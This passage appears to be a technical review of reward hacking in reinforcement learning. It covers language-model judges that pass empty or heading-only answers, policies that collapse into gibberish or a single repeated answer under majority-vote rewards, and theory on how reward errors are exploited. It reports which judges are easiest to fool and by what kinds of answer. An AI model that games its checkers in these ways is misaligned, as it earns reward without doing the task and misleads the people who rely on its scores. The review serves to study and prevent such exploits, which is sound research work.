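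Retraining alone did not prevent the collapse. The amount of motion reached 83.7 after 350 updates but fell to 16.7 by update 450. CoRe therefore also stops rewarding further increases in the score once a generated video scores as high as a matching real one, and adds a term that keeps the two videos similar in the reward model's internal features. After 600 updates, motion was at 86.7, up from 68.1 before training, but image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4 and subject consistency from 96.4 to 92.9.

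The average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1, entirely because of the added motion. The average of the other five fell from 84.1 to 83.5. It is also unclear how long CoRe remains stable, because its results are reported for only 600 updates. A version with retraining alone and a lower learning rate still produced plenty of motion after 400 updates but had collapsed by update 750.

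## Language-model judges and majority votes used as answer keys

Most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so if the developers already know it, a judge only has to decide whether two answers match. A model can still learn to exploit this kind of judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model against one, and the model ended up answering almost every question with a short heading and no solution under it. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

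Other developers train without known answers and treat the model's most common answer to each question as correct. This has sharply raised scores on mathematics tests, but in some longer runs the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

### Why matching by rule was not enough

A program that compares text exactly will reject "180 minutes" if the reference answer is "3 hours". Rule-based checkers also convert notation and simplify expressions, but nobody can write a rule for every equivalent form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured how many correct answers such checkers miss in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They collected 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels agreed closely with people's.

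More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on one of the more difficult problem sets. On general science questions, a widely used rule-based checker recognised only 47% of correct answers. The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with less standard answers, so better policies go unrewarded for more of their correct answers.

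A language model can recognise that two differently written answers mean the same thing. On VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 94% of cases correctly, compared with 67% for a rule-based checker. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 language models on 168 cases, then trained policies with both kinds of checker. Using a strong language model as the checker made the most difference when the answers were hard to verify.

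### Answers with nothing in them

In the run that collapsed, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model about ten times larger. It was given the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, and output yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the KL divergence from the initial policy rose sharply despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the answers consisted of the same heading. Nearly all the others contained an introduction to a step-by-step solution but no solution.

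To test whether other judges had the same weakness, they wrote ten answers without content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were words that usually introduce a solution, in four languages. They paired these with about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Whenever a judge marked one of these answers correct, it was a false positive. In the table, the highest rate is for one of the ten answers on one benchmark.

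| Judge | Empty answers passed, average | Highest rate | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
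| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models fine-tuned to check answers. The others are general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Accuracy on VerifyBench is a poor guide to how often a judge passes empty answers. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate there, but Qwen2.5 72B passed more than four times as many empty answers as GPT-4o. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for one answer. General-Verifier passed fewer than 10% of empty answers overall, but 87% when a particular heading was given as the answer to a competition problem. Training would favour that heading over the nine other empty answers.

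Larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, so the policy's answer has little effect on the verdict. They observed Claude 4 doing this occasionally.

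Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt gave some support to this idea. The share of empty answers that Qwen2.5 72B passed fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended questions. Leaving out the question is also less practical for open-ended questions, because a judge often needs it to decide whether two long answers agree.

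Asking the judge to explain its reasoning, then taking the majority of five verdicts, lowered the average for Qwen2.5 72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 13% to 40%.

### Teaching the judge to reject them

Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM, then trained a new model, Master-RM-7B, from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point. They made the new examples by asking GPT-4o mini to solve questions, keeping only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the task, and labelling it as incorrect. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples.

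| | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answers passed, average | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Empty answers passed, highest rate | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on the harder version | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The extra examples removed most of the remaining false positives without making the model noticeably too strict. Ordinary fine-tuning had probably removed more, since Qwen2.5 7B marked 12.6% of the empty answers correct before any fine-tuning, though with a different prompt. The labels for that fine-tuning came from Qwen2.5 72B, the judge that the collapsed policy had exploited. A judge's labels on ordinary answers can therefore train a model that is much harder to fool than the judge.

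A list of banned phrases would offer less protection. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of their openers and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. GPT-4o marked one of them correct on half of the arithmetic questions. They did not test Master-RM-7B on these phrases or train a policy against it, so its resistance to ten fixed inputs doesn't rule out weaknesses that a policy might find over thousands of updates.

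### A better checker and a worse policy

Huang and colleagues compared checkers on fixed answers and in training. They first checked each answer with rules, then sent only the rejected answers to a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy earned the reward if either checker passed its answer. For the second step, they tried a general model, then a version they had fine-tuned to check answers. The policies trained with each model both started from Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0% on six mathematics tests before training.

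In the table, precision (the share of passes that were correct) and the true positive rate cover only answers that the rules had rejected. The last column gives the policy's accuracy at its best point in training.

| Second checker | Precision | True positive rate | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| General model | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% | 55.6% |

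The general model recovered correct answers that the rules had missed, and the policy trained with it kept its 2.3-point advantage over training with rules alone as training continued. The fine-tuned model was better on both measures before training, but training with it produced a weaker policy.

After about 450 updates, the reward from the fine-tuned checker rose abruptly. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint, and its scores did not rise with the reward and fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to write single characters or long stretches of meaningless text. The rules correctly rejected these answers, but in this design rejected answers go to the language-model checker, so the rules could not stop it from wrongly accepting them.

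GPT-4o is an imperfect reference here because Zhao and colleagues found that it also marks some empty answers correct. If it did so in these checks, the true decline was steeper than its grades showed. The policy's scores on separate mathematics tests also fell, so GPT-4o's grades of the training questions are not the only evidence of a collapse.

Huang and colleagues then tested the checkers on 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The fine-tuned checker passed 29.5% of answers made of empty symbols. The general model passed 23.6%, although the policy trained with it had shown no sign of exploiting this flaw. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find it. The policy may also have missed it by chance, because training can't reinforce an empty answer until the policy produces one. A run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe for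 a stronger policy.

Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues also added the question to the prompts of their fine-tuned checkers, and this change made judges easier to fool in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Whether the prompt included the question could also help explain why Qwen2.5 72B passed only 1.2% of deceptive answers in one study and 66.8% of empty ones in the other, although the answers and the rest of the prompts differed too. A judge's false positive rate depends on its prompt and the questions, so an engineer who changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

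The most robust checkers in this study, two versions of a model called xVerify, had also been fine-tuned. They return a verdict without writing out their reasoning first, so there is no intermediate text for a deceptive answer to influence. In a further training run with the 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the policy did not collapse.

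### Taking the majority answer as correct

All these methods require someone to supply the reference answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *TTRL*. Their method samples many answers to each question from the current policy, takes the most common final answer as the label, and rewards every sample that agrees with it. They called it test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test questions, without using the correct answers.

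Suppose the policy answers three questions eight times each, and the correct answer to each question is 24.

| Question | Eight final answers | Label | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 24, 24, 24, 12, 18, 30, 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 30, 30, 30, 24, 24, 12, 18, 36 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 30, 30, 12, 18, 36, 40, 42, 48 | 30 | 0 | 2 |

For question A, the rewards match those from a true answer key. For question B, the average reward is 3/8. After the program subtracts this average, each answer of 30 counts as +0.625 and every other answer as −0.375. The update therefore makes 30 more likely and 24 less likely, and 30 will probably win the next vote by a wider margin.

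Question C shows why Zuo and colleagues think even wrong labels can be useful. Six wrong answers get zero, as they should, so six of the eight rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, only 37% of the first labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the wrong label too.

The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, when the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is also wrong. The zeros correctly given to other wrong answers discourage those mistakes, but only the wrong answer that won the vote is directly reinforced. The useful positive rewards come from the questions with correct labels.

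### What voting can gain

With many samples, the average reward on a question equals the probability of the policy's most common answer. Training can raise this to 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a policy answers one question correctly 40% of the time, more often than it gives any other answer. On a second question, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and its most common answer, which is wrong, 30% of the time. If training makes the policy always give the answer that was most common at the start, its accuracy becomes 100% on the first question and zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, although the policy can no longer solve the second question.

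Zuo and colleagues found that, after training, a small model's average accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, was more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. If training on one question had no effect on answers to the others, accuracy could not have risen above that of the initial vote. Practice on some questions must therefore have improved answers to others, enough to change some of the wrong majorities.

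Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were the most striking:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, training on the majority vote worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. Other models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B's average over the same four tests rose from 26.8% to 35.0%, and a model from Mistral did not improve on AIME at all. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the six main models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. These gains may be small partly because there are only a few options to choose from, so wrong answers can't be as varied as they are when the answer is a number.

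Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens and 71% were correct. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably failing for reasons other than difficulty, such as not finishing or not stating a clear answer. Training on agreement among samples can teach it to finish and to state its answer clearly without giving it any new knowledge.

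The gain also shrank as problems got harder, from 45 percentage points on the easiest to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails if the model knows too little about the task to begin with. Unsuitable settings, such as the wrong sampling temperature, also made some runs fail.

### One answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the same reward over longer runs on larger sets of problems. At each step, they sampled 32 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 16 questions. They measured accuracy on three competition tests that the model had not trained on.

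At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance achieved with correct answers. Accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions each, before the policy had gone through all the problems once, and then fell sharply. On the easier MATH problems, the same collapse appeared only after more than two passes through the data.

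As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose to nearly its maximum and the KL divergence jumped. The policy wrote what looked like random text, followed by almost the same final answer for every question. Majority voting gives this behaviour the highest possible reward because the samples always agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward does not favour a correct answer over a consistent wrong one, so prolonged training can be expected to produce this behaviour whenever it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

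Shafayat and colleagues also trained directly on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, as Zuo and colleagues had done, and found no collapse. The samples for nearly every question came to agree, but accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that the updates stopped before the policy learned to give the same answer to every question, because once all the samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero. On a large set, new questions on which the samples still disagree would keep pushing the policy further towards agreement. This would explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions about nearly the same reward.

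Three changes helped on the larger set:

- They stopped training at the peak. Because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers was enough to find it.
- They took the majority vote once, from the initial model, and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good. A policy that always answers 30 then earns a reward only on questions with 30 as the stored label.
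- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the initial model's accuracy or by how strongly its samples agreed. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the level of training on all the problems with correct answers.

Choosing problems by how often the initial model's answers agree requires no answer key, but it can't remove a question to which the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

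### Later attempts to repair the vote

Some researchers still use the plain majority vote, as in *TTVS* (2026), which describes it as a robust reward. Others have tried to correct it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pattern in question B, where a popular wrong answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. It proposes checking answers with external tools before they influence the label.

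*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding information. An answer that matches the label earns the same reward whether the label won by 9 votes to 8 or by 16 to 1, and all other answers earn zero, however popular they were. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. When agreement is weaker, it relies more on marking unlikely answers as wrong. This should help early in training, when narrow votes are common, but it would not detect the collapsed policy in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, because that policy's answers agreed almost perfectly.

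Fixed labels avoid that problem because the policy can't change them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly takes its labels from a second view of the data or from a source separate from the current policy. These methods make it harder to earn reward by agreement alone, but none guarantees that the label is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

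### Is a checker's job really easier?

Supporters of these rewards reasonably argue that an imperfect checker is good enough if, among the answers the policy produces, it passes correct ones more often than wrong ones. Random mistakes then slow training without changing its direction. Checking can also be much easier than solving. Someone who can't solve an equation can still substitute a proposed value and see whether it works.

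The early results support this. Huang and colleagues' general model recovered only about half of the correct answers that the rules had missed, and about a third of the answers it passed were wrong, yet training with it still improved the policy. Training on majority-vote labels also raised accuracy for hundreds of steps, even though many of the labels were wrong.

But the policy's outputs change during training, so a judge that meets the condition at the start may not meet it later. Suppose a judge grades ordinary answers almost perfectly but passes 67% of empty ones, the average for Qwen2.5 72B. The average reward for a real attempt is then roughly the policy's chance of solving the question, so an empty answer earns more on any question the policy solves less than 67% of the time. A stronger policy gains less from empty answers, but they still earn more than real attempts on the hardest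 questions.

An easy check also helps only if the judge carries it out. A judge with the reference answer in its prompt has almost nothing to work out. Qwen2.5 72B rejected every empty answer to the arithmetic questions when the question was removed from the prompt, so it could compare an answer with the reference. But it did not reliably do so when it could also solve the problem.

A majority vote compares several of the policy's own attempts at a problem, without any separate check. It helps only while the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. This advantage shrinks as training makes the attempts more alike. When they all agree, the vote is only as accurate as a single attempt and cannot correct the policy's mistakes.

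## Which reward errors do damage and which do not

An imperfect checker can be good enough if its mistakes are random. But almost every proxy reward is hackable in the formal sense, so the damage in practice depends on which of its errors training reaches and reinforces.

### Random errors

If a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay fixed, a policy that succeeds with probability s earns an average reward of

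s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)s.

Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR *Youden's index*, or J. If J is positive, a policy with a higher success rate always gets a higher reward, so the judge ranks policies correctly.

Suppose a poor judge passes 60% of successes and 30% of failures. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets 0.45. The better policy still gets more reward, although its lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 9. If the judge instead passes 30% of successes and 60% of failures, the two policies get 0.54 and 0.45, and training favours the worse one.

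A more accurate judge can be a worse source of reward. When 5% of attempts succeed, a judge that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J (the pass rate for successes minus the pass rate for failures) is zero, so a policy learns nothing from it. A judge that passes 90% of successes and 70% of failures is right only 33% of the time, but its J is 0.2 and a policy can learn from it.

How fast the policy learns depends on the training method. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation σ. In their simplest model, the success rate changes at a speed proportional to

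(J/σ) · [s(1 − s)]².

The sign of J determines whether training makes the model better or worse. To test this, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit-test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of test problems. The table gives its success rate after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. The speeds are calculated by putting the starting success rate into the formula, and are shown as percentages of the speed with a perfect judge.

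| TPR | FPR | J | Initial speed | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 52% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 52% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 23% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −7% | 0.2% |

Training did not work equally well with the two judges that had a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but their formula predicts faster late progress when a judge has no false negatives, which would favour the judge that did worse. The difference more likely arises at the start of training, when most attempts fail. At that stage, a judge with many false positives produces rewards that vary a lot because of its errors, so σ is large and learning is slow.

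J fell much further in the last row than the predicted speed suggests. Rad and colleagues point out that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the length limit. These automatically count as failures, which could push J lower.

They say that noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final result. Their runs were too short to confirm this, because the noisy ones had not caught up when training ended. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates on another programming task. The best average test reward was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. When one rate was 50% and the other 5%, the reward was slightly lower with more false positives (0.878) than with more false negatives (0.896). When the rates were 50% and 15%, it was lower with more false negatives (0.860) than with more false positives (0.886). These are single runs, so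 they don't establish which error is worse in general.

### When random errors still cost something

With a KL penalty, judge errors that would otherwise only slow training can permanently lower the success rate. If the judge's errors are random each time it grades a rollout, the average reward is FPR + J for a success and FPR for a failure. The best penalised policy then multiplies the initial odds of success by exp(J/β), compared with exp(1/β) under a perfect judge. With an initial success rate of 5% and β = 0.2, that policy succeeds 89% of the time under a perfect judge but only 19% of the time when J is 0.3. More training does not close this gap. Reducing β in proportion to J does, but only if the errors are random.

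Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reward errors and found that tolerance for them varies widely. One Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Some results suggest that a model can improve even when its reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Training may have strengthened a style of reasoning that the Qwen model already had, or the model may have already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence that noise does little harm may not apply to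 other models.

An engineer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The standard way to remove this kind of error is to replace each reward r with (r − FPR)/J. For the judge that passes 60% of successes and 30% of failures, a pass then counts as 2.33 and a fail as −1. Successes average 0.6 × 2.33 − 0.4 = 1 and failures average 0.3 × 2.33 − 0.7 = 0, the averages an error-free judge would give. But the individual rewards vary more, and the variation grows as J approaches zero.

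### Errors that the policy can cause

The calculation no longer holds when the policy can raise the FPR by failing in ways that the judge accepts. Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Raising the success rate by ten points adds (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.08 to the average reward. Raising the FPR by ten points also adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, because 80% of the attempts are failures. Both changes increase the reward equally, so training may produce whichever is easier. Robometer's high scores for opening the wrong drawer were an error of this kind, because the arm could repeat the movement.

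*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared reward errors by training two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding one flaw at a time to a perfect checker. With the perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

In one experiment, the checker accepted every answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to begin with it and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones and the model stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote text resembling computer code and made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

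To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured the *conditional advantage* of a phrase, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are, according to the true reward. Rewarding a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse. When the conditional advantage was positive, training usually reached a plateau, even if the phrase was rare at first, because the phrase spread along with correct answers. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

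A smaller error can also do more damage than a larger one. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing only answers on one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final results worse, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

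False negatives were far less harmful, even when they were systematic. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a policy can't avoid every false negative this way. If a checker rejects all answers to one kind of question, the policy can't learn from those questions.

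Systematic false positives do not always spread, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports training with ordinary unit tests that were too lenient but still had a positive J. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of three model families, and in one it tended to fall. Close to half of the unearned reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks whose weak tests an engineer could have identified beforehand. Stable error rates are therefore reassuring about training as a whole, but they don't rule out problems on individual tasks.

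### When a wrong score helps

Reward errors can also help a policy learn. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed this by following how probability moves between outputs during training. In their main example, each output y has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more likely. Training changes the logit at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

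where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score. A common output with a fairly good score can therefore grow faster than a rare output with the best score.

Suppose a robot has to place a cup on a shelf. At first, it places the cup in 1% of attempts, holds it over the shelf in 19% and leaves it on the table in 80%. Suppose also that these outcomes have true values of 1, 0.8 and 0, and that the reward model scores them all correctly. The average reward is 0.162, so the logit for placing the cup rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.838 = 0.008, while the logit for holding it rises at 0.19 × 0.638 = 0.121.

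In a numerical solution of the equation, the robot holds the cup over the shelf in about 95% of attempts after 25 units of training time (a unit is one update at a learning rate of 1, or 1,000 updates at 0.001). The share of attempts in which it places the cup falls to about 0.13%, then slowly rises until placing the cup becomes the most common outcome. The table shows how the results change with the true value of holding the cup or with its score.

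| True value of holding | Score for holding | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | None | 90% placed after more than 4,000 units |
| 0.8 | 0 | Beneficial | 90% placed after about 75 units |
| 0 | 0.8 | Harmful | Same delay, with almost no true reward meanwhile |
| 0 | 1.2 | Harmful | The robot keeps holding the cup |

In the second row, the reward model wrongly gives no credit for a fairly good attempt, and the robot learns more than 50 times faster. The last two rows show the two harmful errors that Shang and colleagues identify. A bad output that scores above the best one draws the policy towards it permanently, which is ordinary reward hacking. A bad output with a middling score is easier to overlook, because the reward model still ranks the best output first. This problem also doesn't show up in the exponential tilt, which describes the policy at the end of penalised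 training but not how the policy changes during training.

The delay would probably be longer in practice, because the equation uses exact averages while real training uses only sampled rollouts. If the robot places the cup in 0.13% of attempts, a batch of eight contains a success about once in 100 batches.

Shang and colleagues call an error benign if it has little effect on training. One kind leaves an output's score below the policy's average, so the output still becomes less frequent. This would happen if the reward model gave 0.1 for leaving the cup on the table. The other kind affects outputs that the initial policy almost never produces. But the proof that these errors are benign covers only a limited training time, and the outputs must start out exponentially rarer for it to cover a longer one. An error on a rare output may therefore be harmless in a short run but dominate a long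 one.

### Testing the categories

Shang and colleagues used these categories to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce that answer. They trained four language models, each with 13 reward models, and used another reward model's scores as the true reward.

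The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure was a reliable way to choose a reward model. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

A second experiment tested partial credit. A language model had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its answer with a verb and meeting another formal requirement. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

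Partial credit sometimes worked where the stricter reward failed. The stricter reward gives a policy nothing to learn from if it never follows both instructions. This may be why Lee and colleagues found that progress scores worked better than pass-or-fail scores for robots. Partial credit helps when it leads towards the full task, but it can hold the policy back when completing the easy part is much more common than completing the whole task.

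The theory behind these results is simpler than real training. It covers a single request and a policy with a fixed set of features, whereas a neural network applies what it learns about one output to similar ones. Shang and colleagues found that if a mediocre output resembles the best one, learning the mediocre output may not delay learning the best, but if their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best output.

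### A small average error and a large loss

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on a fixed set of data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a low average error on that data does not guarantee low *regret*, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best possible one.

Suppose a reward model is correct except in one state, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The state's true reward is 0 but the model gives it 1, so the average error is 0.001. If the best policy earns a true reward of 0.9, a policy that always goes to the misscored state earns a higher proxy reward but a true reward of 0, so its regret is 0.9. If the state made up 0.01% of the data, the average error would be ten times smaller but the regret would be the same.

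A low average error guarantees low regret if it is small enough compared with the rarest state's share of the data. If every state makes up at least a fraction d of the data and the average error is ε, no single state can have an error above ε/d. The policy with the highest proxy reward then has a regret of at most 2ε/d, because the model can overrate that policy by up to ε/d and underrate the best one by up to the same amount. With d = 0.001, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. For written answers, there are so many possible outputs that d is practically zero and the guarantee is useless.

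The first results by Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy maximises the learned reward without a penalty for moving away from its starting point. They then show that similar problems can persist with regularisation, including the KL penalty. How much the penalty helps depends on its strength, β. Suppose a state that is wrongly scored 1 has a starting probability of 0.1%, and everything else is correctly scored 0.5. The optimal policy under the KL penalty raises that state's probability to 1.2% for β = 0.2, 13% for β = 0.1 and 96% for β = 0.05. The average error on the original data is the same in all three cases.

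Gupta and Joshi cite earlier theory with a similar conclusion, that a few states with corrupted rewards can cause nearly the worst possible regret. Neither result means that a rare error will always take over, because a policy may never find the state where the error occurs, or may find it too late to learn much from it. But a low average error does not guarantee that a rare error won't take over.

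### Very large errors under a KL penalty

The faulty state could gain at most 1 from its error, so a strong enough penalty kept it rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors with no upper limit. Their effect depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Errors are *light-tailed* if the probability of an error above x falls at least as fast as an exponential such as exp(−x), and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/x².

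A policy can exploit very large errors without changing most of its behaviour. Suppose that in a fraction q of its attempts it chooses outputs with an error above x, and otherwise acts as before. This adds at least q · x to the average proxy reward. The table compares the KL divergence for the two kinds of tail.

| Error above | Share of attempts | Added reward, at least | KL with tail 1/x² | KL with tail exp(−x) |
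|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.13 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |

With the exponential tail, the KL divergence grows about as fast as the added reward, so a penalty with β above 1 outweighs the gain. With the heavy tail, the reward keeps growing while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of β makes the penalty outweigh the gain. In the last row, 99.9% of the policy's attempts are unchanged, so the true reward hardly improves even though the proxy reward has risen by at least 1,000. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

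Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. According to the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, this also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, which is a strong assumption. For example, a reward model that favours long answers violates it if people like longer answers up to a point and then find them tiresome.

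Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models by searching for high-scoring outputs, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They still consider heavy-tailed errors a risk for future rewards, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in other real-world data.

Many of the rewards used for robots and mathematics can't have this problem in its strict form. A pass-or-fail verdict, a score from 1 to 5 and a probability all have a maximum, so their errors do too. Robometer and the language-model judges did damage through modest errors that the policy could repeat in a large share of its attempts.

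## How to check a reward before and during training

In the earlier cases, the worst damage came from failures that a policy could repeat, and an average error rate can hide these failures. Engineers can look for them before training by labelling some of the starting policy's attempts. Public benchmarks and comparisons between reward functions can help engineers choose a reward model, but neither replaces these labels. During training, new labels can reveal whether the policy has begun to exploit the reward.

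### A labelled audit

The audit uses rollouts from the policy that the engineer plans to train, on the training tasks. Demonstrations or another policy's attempts are poor substitutes, because a judge's false positive rate depends on the failures it grades.

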